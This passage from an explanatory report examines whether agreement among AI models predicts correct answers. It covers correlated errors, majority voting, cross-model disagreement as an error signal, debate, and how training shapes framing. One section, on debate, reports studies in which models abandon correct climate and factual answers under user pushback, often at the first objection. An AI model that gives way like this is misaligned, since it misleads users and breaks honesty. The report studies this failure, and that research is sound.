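Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the forecasts directly. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while xAI's Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. Similar forecasts can come from shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes. All the models also worked from search results gathered in advance, which may have made their forecasts more similar.

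### Does agreement predict a right answer?

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the source of the small Claude experiment described earlier, tested on a much larger scale whether agreement is a sign of correctness. Fifty-three graduate students each gave a model a set of science or mathematics questions and asked each question 50 times. Nearly all of the 265,000 answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when the answers to a question were more consistent.

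More consistent answers were more likely to be right, but the relation was weak. The rank correlation, which is 1 if more consistent answers are always more likely to be right and 0 if there is no relation, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. It was generally higher in mathematics, where an answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on four-option science questions, where answers agree more often by chance. The largest model was the most consistent on the science questions and had the lowest correlation, 0.20. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

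These figures come from resampling a single model, not from comparing different models. The students also wrote their own prompts, so different runs of the same question mix different people's prompts, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, points out. Nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the test with recorded versions and one fixed prompt, and the largest model was again more consistent than the next size down but no more accurate.

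The evidence on different companies' models is much thinner, and Ding calls it exploratory. It compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67 per cent) | 31 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71 per cent) | 38 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50 per cent) | 27 per cent |

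The chance figures allow for each model's preference for particular answer letters. The excess over chance is too large to be luck for Haiku and Sonnet, but could be luck for Opus, the most capable of the three. Each row covers 12 to 15 questions, so one or two different answers would change the percentages noticeably.

In the same data, GPT-4.1 and each Claude model gave the same answer on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. So when models from different companies agreed, they were wrong somewhere between a fifth and just under half of the time. The questions were very hard, and the answer key may have been wrong on at least one of them.

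### The models of 2026

Later measurements on newer models mostly find substantial correlations too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers 400 times. Each model matched the dataset's label 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

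Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66 per cent of the time, and their errors correlated at just 0.20. Between the leading models and the small ones, the correlation was 0.07. Part of that low figure comes from the difference in error rates, so a small model is a less useful second opinion than the figure suggests. When one model is wrong 11 per cent of the time and another 34 per cent, their error correlation can't exceed 0.49, even if the weaker model repeats every one of the stronger model's errors. The weaker model also raises many false alarms by disagreeing when the stronger one is right.

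*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average error correlations among 15 models from nine developers of 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen then gave 67 models a set of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. Apparently there are some problems that none of the models can solve, and pairwise averages don't reveal them. Multiple-choice tests can also hide such problems, because at least one of 67 models is likely to guess the right letter. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing the options, all the models failed on 12.7 per cent.

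In these studies, using models from different companies makes little difference to how correlated their errors are. On the easier tests, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On the harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. For the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. Liu's figures from the opening section fit the same pattern.

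Errors can also be highly correlated among less accurate models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 between the weaker performers' error scores. This figure does not account for some tasks being harder than others.

None of this is good evidence that error correlation has been falling. The tasks and accuracy levels differ too much for the numbers to show a trend over time, and the 2025 figures of 42 and 60 per cent are not correlations. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tracked successive releases from six developers, but on open-ended choices with no right answer. Newer models gave somewhat more conventional answers, but the trend could not be distinguished from chance when small models were compared only with small ones and large with large.

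### Where the shared errors come from

Spiro and Ding both suggest shared training text as a cause. This is plausible because developers all collect much of the public internet, but none of these studies tested it by training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text. Spiro offers indirect evidence that models inherited human biases. Across five topics, the models' average errors resembled those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are very few, and both sets of errors were again calculated by subtracting the same outcomes.

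Developers also train models on text written by other models, which could pass one model's mistakes to another. Whether this causes shared errors remains largely untested. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep such copying from driving their results, but that doesn't rule out copying between companies.

Similar feedback training is another possible cause of shared mistakes, because developers may reward much the same habits when they grade their models' answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues applied one kind of feedback training to three small models, and the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, and the direction of the change depended on which models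 they included. The experiment counts against the idea that any feedback training quickly produces correlations like those of the leading models, but it can't rule out an effect from the far longer training that commercial models receive.

Question difficulty may still help explain why leading models fail on the same questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was, the correlation among leading models hardly moved, from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by the small models' failures, which had almost no relation to the leading models' failures, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

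Models' answers on multiple-choice tests also reflect habits that have little to do with knowledge. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, wherever the right answer was placed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found a strong shared pattern of letter preferences across 24 models, but the pattern depended on a single very small model. Letter habits probably matter less among the best models.

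The best-tested cause of shared mistakes is a wrong answer that looks right, which can mislead people too. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of understanding conversations, people who answered wrongly tended to choose the same wrong option. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a modest correlation of 0.32 between the wrong options that models and students favoured in reading tests. Knight and Leveson's programmers also made the same geometrical mistakes without copying one another, so two models would probably still share some errors even if they had no training text in common.

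In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to subtract this effect for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models. If a question has a very tempting wrong answer, the baseline of expected shared failures is high, so two models that both choose that answer add little to the excess over the baseline. The pairs still shared more failures than the baseline predicted, by roughly 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible excess. Some of that excess may still come from question difficulty, because the baseline accounts for tempting answers but assumes that each model is as likely to err on easy questions as on hard ones.

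The excess shared failure also varied from pair to pair. Tieman and Markou collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together, after correcting for how often each character appeared. Pairs whose texts had the least in common had an excess of 0.086, about half the 0.167 for pairs whose texts had the most in common. The excess was almost the same for pairs whose answers were furthest apart in meaning (0.139) as for the closest pairs (0.141), so choosing models because their advice differed in meaning would have done little to reduce their shared mistakes on these tests.

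## When does combining models make answers more accurate?

Models that share many of their mistakes can still correct one another on the rest. How much this helps depends on how people combine the answers. The size of a reported gain also depends on whether researchers compared the combined answers with those of a typical model or the best one.

### Voting

Liu tested voting as a way to choose among existing answers. Qwen3-235B, one of Alibaba's larger models, wrote twelve solutions to each of the thirty problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Four models from different developers, including Qwen, then solved each problem once, and a program picked whichever of the twelve solutions had the most support among those four answers. The program picked a right solution for 17 problems, the most possible, because the other 13 had no right solution among the twelve. Qwen's most common answer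 was right 11 times, and the solution Qwen scored highest was right 9 times.

The gains were smaller on other tests. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent on olympiad problems and from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions, where the difference could be luck. Some of the gain may also have come from panel members that were better at mathematics than Qwen, rather than from voting. Liu removed that advantage in the equal-accuracy comparison described in the opening section, and the panel still gained at least 12.5 points on the 2024 competition. That is the best evidence for a large gain from voting, but it comes from only thirty problems. On the 2025 competition and the science questions, the difference between a panel and one resampled model ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

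Liu also derived a formula that predicts how often a panel's most common answer will be right. It needs the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation r, and s, the share of wrong answers that fall on a single tempting wrong answer. It assumes that each question has its own difficulty, which affects all the models alike. For somebody relying on agreement, the most useful part is the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1:

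chance of a unanimous error = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

Suppose three models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which makes k equal to 1. When the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60 per cent of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is wrong 73 per cent of the time, so all three are wrong on 8.8 per cent of questions. If s is 0.6, all three choose the tempting answer in 21.6 per cent of those cases, or 1.9 per cent of all questions. If their errors were independent, they would all choose it on only 0.17 per cent of questions.

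Across seven tests, the formula's predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and by almost ten at worst. It predicts only the vote's accuracy, so finding out whether a vote will beat another method requires measuring that method too. All three inputs require questions with known answers, and Liu suggests a few hundred. Collecting that many is possible for a company that asks thousands of similar questions, but not for a person with only one.

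The accuracy of unanimous answers varied widely by subject. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a broad mathematics test and 70.2 per cent of the time on a general knowledge test with ten options per question. On the science questions they were right 76.9 per cent of the time, although they agreed on only about 26 of the 198. Liu examined the six unanimous science answers that the program had marked wrong and found that two were right. On the other four questions, the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb. For example, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

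Liu's results also suggest a way to ask fewer models. Asking two models first, and the other two only when the first two disagreed, was as accurate as asking all four every time. On the broad mathematics test, this method took an average of 2.2 answers per problem.

### Why a vote can lose to one model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for voting. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly. The majority answer of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models can recover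 it.

The 98.4 per cent figure is no evidence that the group knew the answers. If 15 programs picked options at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7 per cent of four-option questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

However, shared errors greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The 15 models averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

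The majority vote was almost ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, losing only to the top four, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they say that majority voting does not help. Using the vote was a better choice than picking one of the 15 at random, but anyone who already knew which models were strongest would have done better to ask one of those.

This explains much of the apparent conflict with Liu, who mostly compared the panel with one model sampled repeatedly. Manrique and colleagues compared it with the best of 15 models, which they could identify only after marking the answers. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, made both kinds of comparison for 586 teams of fairly strong, evenly matched models. They gave each team and each single model the same total number of answers, usually 40, and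 took the most common answer. On average, teams were 9.7 per cent more accurate than their weakest member, 3.7 per cent more accurate than their median member and 1.3 per cent more accurate than their best member.

The Colombian panel was also very uneven. Its models' accuracies ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent, yet each had one vote. Uneven accuracy can make a small panel worse than its best member, even if the models' errors are independent. For example, if one such model is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 65 per cent, the majority is right only 83 per cent of the time because the weaker two often outvote the strong one. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

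How much combining models helps also depends on the type of question. A competition problem in mathematics has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so models that get it wrong rarely give the same answer. A legal question with four options has only three wrong answers, and one of them is often tempting, so models are more likely to make the same mistake. Some of the hardest Colombian questions also depended on a document the models did not have or a court ruling issued after their training, and adding more models from the same period could not have supplied either.

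### Disagreement as a warning

A panel of models can be useful even if nobody counts its votes, because disagreement can show which answers need checking. Comparing models can also expose errors that resampling a single model misses because that model makes them every time, such as always naming Harold Pym as the engineer of the 1987 traffic scheme.

In one automated version of this check, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer but writes nothing. A program records the probability that the second model assigns to each piece of text in the answer. Cross-model perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of these probabilities. If the second model gives each piece a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. Researchers describe a high value as surprise. In one example, a Llama model wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second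 World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested this in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, using small open models. They scored each warning signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer would get a higher warning value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The averages below come from pairs in which the second model was at least five points more accurate than the first:

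| Warning signal | General knowledge, multiple choice | Trivia, no documents | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from the first model only | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers separately, and a program compares the answers | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model judges whether the first answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

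Perplexity did much better than resampling on the multiple-choice questions, where the first model was often wrong without seeming unsure. For one pair of models on those questions, perplexity was about nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than in all other cases. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute, which suits a company checking millions of answers. Chatbot users usually can't see these probabilities, but they can ask the second model the same question, which worked at least as well on all three tests. The 0.90 in mathematics is probably too favorable, though, because the second model was often far better at arithmetic than the first, so when they disagreed, the first was usually wrong.

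Perplexity fails when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. For a Mistral and a Qwen model with almost equal accuracy on trivia, it scored 0.42, slightly worse than a coin toss. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same questions.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meanings of whole answers instead. A program gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, which yields two averages:

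self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among one model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

Resampling a model can't detect the part of total uncertainty that remains after subtracting self-disagreement. If a model's answers hardly vary but differ greatly from other models' answers, self-disagreement might be 0.05 and total uncertainty 0.60, a gap of 0.55. Among the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, this gap was clearly larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

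The researchers tested five models of similar size from different companies, taking two answers from each and comparing the result with ten answers from one model. Total uncertainty was a better warning than self-disagreement on average in all ten tasks. It also worked better for two larger models of the time on short factual questions, where the same score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still poor. The practical gains were modest. On questions that require combining several facts, 69.2 per cent of the remaining answers were correct after discarding the fifth with the highest total uncertainty, compared with 66.2 per cent after discarding by self-disagreement. On a test of common misconceptions, total uncertainty did slightly worse, at 73.0 per cent compared with 75.0.

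In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh recommends choosing models from different companies and says this simple approach worked better than more complex ones. This may be consistent with the small effect of company in the error correlations above, because one of the alternatives the team tried was adding random noise to a single model, which produces near-copies of it. Two quite different models from one company might have worked almost as well.

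Combining models works best when there is one right answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so a large difference between them is weak evidence of an error. Three models asked whether to close the high street could likewise give very different answers without making a factual mistake.

Till and colleagues measure disagreement with "consortium entropy". Their program groups answers that mean the same thing, calculates each group's share p of all answers, and adds up −p × log p over the groups. If one model gives the same name forty times, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks safe. If four models give ten answers each, and three always name one engineer while the fourth always names another, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56. In the 586 well-matched teams, this measure separated right from wrong answers 5.6 per cent better than resampling the median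 member, but only 1.8 per cent better than resampling the best one. With weaker models, it raised more false alarms because one of them often disagreed with a right answer.

All these methods can catch an error that one model makes every time, provided the other models don't make it too. Till and colleagues found that stronger teams benefited more reliably. They suggest that strong models repeat their wrong answers more consistently, which makes resampling less useful and leaves more errors for a second model to catch. That fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. But strong models also share more errors, which leaves fewer for a second model to catch. Till and colleagues tested only models much weaker than today's leading ones, so it is unclear which effect is larger now.

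### Critics

When Gorbett and Jana showed a second model an answer and asked whether it was right, its judgment was close to worthless (last row of their table), but having the same model answer the question separately and comparing the two answers gave a good warning of errors. The models had at most eight billion weights, and the test used only the probability of "yes", so a leading model that writes out detailed criticism may well do far better. Still, it seems sensible to have a critic work out its own answer before it receives the draft.

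A critic can also add errors by objecting to correct claims. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 90 of them correct. The critic catches six of the ten errors but also objects to nine of the correct claims. If the model revising the draft accepts every objection, it corrects six errors and introduces nine, leaving 13 instead of ten. If it checks the objections against a source and rejects six of the nine mistaken ones, the draft ends up with seven errors.

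Microsoft reports a gain from pairing GPT and Claude in Critique, but this is the company's own result. A comparison with one model alone can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model, because a second pass by the same model might have found some of the same gaps and weak sources. A fairer test would give GPT the same extra computation to review its own draft and count how many correct statements each reviewer spoiled.

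### Debate and the habit of giving in

A debate in which three models answer and then revise twice produces nine answers, and each revision also requires processing the other models' text. The same money would buy at least nine separate answers for a plain vote, so debate is worth its cost only if it beats that vote, not just a single answer. There is little evidence that it does. Till and colleagues cite *More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, as showing that sampling many answers and voting did better than debate. Liu describes the gains of multi-model methods over one well-prompted model as contested.

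A debate can deprive the reader of useful information even when it does not reduce accuracy. Suppose the three independent judges from the earlier voting example, each right 80 per cent of the time, hold a debate in which the dissenter always gives in to the majority. The final answer is the same as in a vote, but every debate ends in unanimity. The reader can no longer tell the answers that were unanimous from the start, which were right 98.5 per cent of the time, from the two-to-one answers, which were right only 80 per cent of the time.

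Debate improves accuracy only if models switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. That is plausible when an argument is easy to check, as in a proof. Till and colleagues point out that in a vote, several models with the same misconception can outvote the only one that has the right information on an obscure subject. Debate could fix this by letting that model give its reasons.

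Models often give in to objections without good reason. UNESCO and University College London tested this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report published on 16 November 2026. Their researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting made-up evidence. According to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), every model gave way on some questions, and about eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* adds that accuracy started at around 90 per cent and fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept objecting.

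Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports the eight-in-ten figure differently, as the share of all cases in which the models moved away from correct facts. That is inconsistent with the fall in accuracy, because a drop of 31 to 35 points from about 90 means the models gave up only between a third and two-fifths of their right answers. If eight in ten of those changes came at the first objection, mild disagreement alone overturned nearly a third of the right answers. This is less dramatic than the headline but still serious, since the first objection contained no evidence.

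Longer arguments can have a much larger effect. In *SPINE* (2026), one model played a user who kept arguing with an AI assistant and had to add a new argument, example or detail in every turn. On 100 questions built on a false assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in about half of the time within five turns and 92 per cent of the time within 25. Making its output more or less random hardly changed these rates, so its giving in was not just due to chance.

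Both experiments tested pressure from real or simulated users, and models may react differently to text identified as another model's. But many people apply the same kind of user pressure when they tell one chatbot that another disagrees with it. If the first chatbot then changes its answer, that is weak evidence that the second was right.

It may be better to present both answers together in a new conversation, because a judge that has not yet answered has nothing to retract and so avoids some of the pressure to give in. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Kim and Khashabi that models changed their assessments when an objection came as a follow-up, but judged correctly when they received both arguments side by side. It also describes a more hopeful result for debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that training models to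 argue more persuasively helped a separate judge reach the truth.

### Forecasts

People usually combine forecasts by averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, so averaging their forecasts should reduce the squared error by roughly a seventh. That is a worthwhile improvement for very little work, and nobody needs to know which model is best.

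Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Spiro's three models all overestimated how often events would happen, so their average would too. Somebody with a record of past forecasts could measure this tendency and subtract it, and could also use the record to help choose which models to combine. Going by Aitchison and colleagues' data, Grok 4 would be a more promising addition to Gemini 3 Pro than the more similar GPT-5, provided Grok 4's forecasts are about as accurate.

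### What predicts a gain

Till and colleagues' results show how much the choice of models matters. Among teams whose members were both strong and evenly matched, 92 per cent gave more accurate answers than their best member alone, and the same share were better than that member at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the second measure, the share was 81 per cent when members only had to be strong and 68 per cent when they only had to be evenly matched. A weak model can still contribute, but giving it an equal vote is risky.

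The models' errors also need to differ. Liu tried many combinations of two to five models and found that those with less correlated errors tended to gain more over their best member. The strength of this relationship ranged from a correlation of 0.32 to 0.66, depending on the test. Strong, evenly matched models tend to share the most errors, as the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test did, so a person choosing a panel has to accept some overlap. The surest way to find a useful second model is to try several on old questions of the same kind, with known answers, and see which one correctly answers those the first model got wrong.

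The last condition is the easiest to meet. Each model should answer before it receives another model's answer or any hint of what the user expects. An official who has pasted Model A's answer into a conversation with Model B can open a new conversation and ask Model B the original question.

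## Why do models agree on the facts and still frame a question differently?

The three answers about closing the high street gave the same traffic count, but one framed the decision as a matter of road safety, another of shop revenue, and the third of fairness to disabled residents. Research on people offers two explanations for why such answers differ.

The communication scholar Robert Entman published the first in 1993. To frame something, in Entman's account, is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. What a writer leaves out is as much a part of the frame as what goes in. In these terms, the three invented answers might look like this:

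| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Collisions at two crossings | Shops could lose customers | Some residents could not reach the pharmacy |
| Cause | Too many cars where people cross | Drivers would shop elsewhere | The plan makes no exceptions |
| Judgement | Safety comes first | The council should protect jobs | The cost should not fall on people with no alternative |
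| Remedy | Close the street | Close it at weekends only | Close it, with permits for disabled drivers |

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested a narrower question, whether wording alone changes people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group chose between the same outcomes but read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22 per cent chose it.

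A reader can convert one frame of this narrower kind into another with arithmetic. If Model A reports that 70 per cent of customers would keep coming and Model B reports that 30 per cent would stop, the reader can subtract either figure from 100 and see that the models agree. Arithmetic doesn't help with Entman's kind. A reader can't calculate from collision figures that some residents need the pharmacy, so someone has to mention them. Most of the framing differences that matter in a cross-check are of Entman's kind.

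### Shared text and separate later training

The usual explanation is that models learn much the same facts because developers train them on much of the same public text, but each company then trains its model further and writes its own principles for how the model should behave. The company also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that its app places before every conversation. These choices affect what the model stresses, advises and leaves out.

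It makes sense that the later choices would affect framings more than facts. Any competent grader will mark 9,000 as the right traffic count, so separate companies' training pushes their models towards the same number. There is no equally clear right answer on whether to open with collisions or with shop takings, so that choice depends on the graders' tastes and the company's principles, which can differ between companies.

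The first half of the explanation is mostly inferred from how often models agree, as was the explanation for shared errors. Experiments support the second half, though only in small models.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took copies of the same base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained them further in different ways. They then asked the models 550 questions on contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. One copy of a small Llama model, trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, with most of that shift coming in the first tenth of the training. A second copy, trained on a set of computer-generated instructions and answers called Alpaca, became only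 1 point more likely to be neutral and 15 points more likely to support immigration. The two copies started out identical, so the later training must have caused the difference.

The chatbot replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that often gave neutral or evasive answers. Bhatia and colleagues think the new models learned to answer this way from those replies. If so, later training can also pass one company's way of handling a question to another company's model.

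Developers usually follow this stage with preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that it rarely changed the models' stances much, apparently because the better and worse answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. In one exception, a method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, for instance Democrats and Republicans. They then built eleven training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. After training, they calculated:

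agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If a model mirrored its training set, a 70 per cent share of one group's answers would produce an agreement of 0.7 with that group. On questions covered in training, all the training methods tended to push agreement further from the middle, so a moderate imbalance in the examples became a larger one in the model's answers. Having the models reason before answering brought agreement back close to the share in the training set. The preference also spread, more weakly, to questions outside the training set.

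Such preferences can be hard to remove. A second round of training on balanced worked examples brought the models back to the middle, but a balanced round of preference optimisation left them nearly as slanted as before. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on a slanted model's answers to tasks with no opinion questions, and the smaller models still acquired the slant. A developer that trains on the output of another company's model could therefore import some of that model's preferences, even if the training data includes no political questions.

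Both experiments used models with at most eight billion weights, and Liu and colleagues' training sets had a far higher proportion of opinion questions than a commercial one probably would. The experiments also measured stances, which are only part of a framing. For example, two models can both recommend closing the high street, one to prevent collisions and the other to attract shoppers on foot.

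### Written principles and system prompts

The largest comparison of commercial models is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". AI models then wrote requests in which serving one value in a pair meant compromising the other. In one request, a user with half an hour before a board meeting wants a punchy paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. A model can do what the user asks or protect the business from a bad decision.

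Twelve models answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of two values. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the value on which the models differed more. The cut-off for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is what results if six responses score 5 and six score 2. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

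That proportion doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice and rewrote many of them so that the user already leaned heavily to one side. The direction of the differences is more informative. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini 2.5 Pro emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok 4 efficiency. For other values, including social equity and personal growth, the pattern varied more from model to model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were the only Google and xAI models in the comparison. The researchers used Claude 4 Opus to identify the values that set each model's responses apart, and its judgments may be biased because other Claude models were being compared.

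Zhang and colleagues examined whether the companies' written principles cause these differences. They could test only OpenAI's, the one detailed document of its kind that was public at the time. Three AI judges checked the responses of five OpenAI models against it. The judges found a problem with all five responses in 0.7 per cent of requests where the models agreed closely, and in 9.7 per cent of requests where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement tends to appear where the document contradicts itself or gives too little guidance, so that each model's response depends on its other training.

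Difficult requests could also cause both the disagreement and the violations, even if the document were perfectly clear. But the document clearly leaves room for interpretation, since any two of the judges agreed on whether a response complied only about 70 per cent of the time. Models trained to follow the same principles can still diverge. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 26,295 requests still strongly divided the five OpenAI models. So the study gives fairly good evidence that unclear principles leave room for different framings, but much weaker evidence that a company's principles produce its models' typical emphasis. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, each on a different company's document, and compare the results.

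There is even less evidence that system prompts cause differences in framing. None of these experiments tested the same model with different companies' system prompts. The prompts probably have some effect, since an experiment described below found that a short description of the user can shift a model's political answers. Researchers also often use models through programming interfaces, which leave out the system prompt in a company's own app, so the published differences may not match what chatbot users see.

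### Four models on healthcare

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides a good example of models that share a principle and draw different recommendations from it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics. Every model then rated how far it agreed with every statement. When the prompt didn't name an author, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every combination of writer and rater.

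The four models' statements on how to organise a healthcare system all supported universal access but recommended different ways to provide it. Those from o3-mini favoured a mixture of public funding and private innovation. DeepSeek's favoured several competing insurers under close regulation, as in Germany or France. Grok 2's and Mistral's both backed a single public payer, but Grok 2's stressed efficiency and cost control, while Mistral's stressed accessibility and primary care. Germani and Spitale based this comparison on representative statements, not a count of all 200, so it doesn't show how consistently each model took its position.

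The ratings barely reflected these differences. Agreement on healthcare stayed above 85 per cent for every pairing, and o3-mini's average agreement was 88.5 per cent with Grok 2's statements, compared with 95 per cent with its own. A model can apparently give a high rating to a draft that recommends a different healthcare system from the one it would have proposed. Asking a second model whether it agrees with an answer is therefore a poor way to find out how that model would have framed the question.

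Taiwan's sovereignty was the exception. On that subject, DeepSeek's average agreement was 92 per cent with its own statements but only 56 per cent with Grok 2's. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek weighed the quality of an argument against the Chinese government's official position. The models disagreed about the conclusion, not just the emphasis. This suggests that the politics of a developer's home country can strongly affect a model's answers on a few topics without affecting most others.

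### Differences that come from chance

Two models' answers can differ even if the models have no lasting difference in priorities. Suppose Model A opens with road safety in six runs out of ten and with shop revenue in four, while Model B does the reverse. If the official asks each model once, the two openings will differ 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the openings of two runs of Model A will differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An official who sees one answer from each model could easily conclude that A prioritises safety and B prioritises business, when most of that contrast comes from chance variation between runs.

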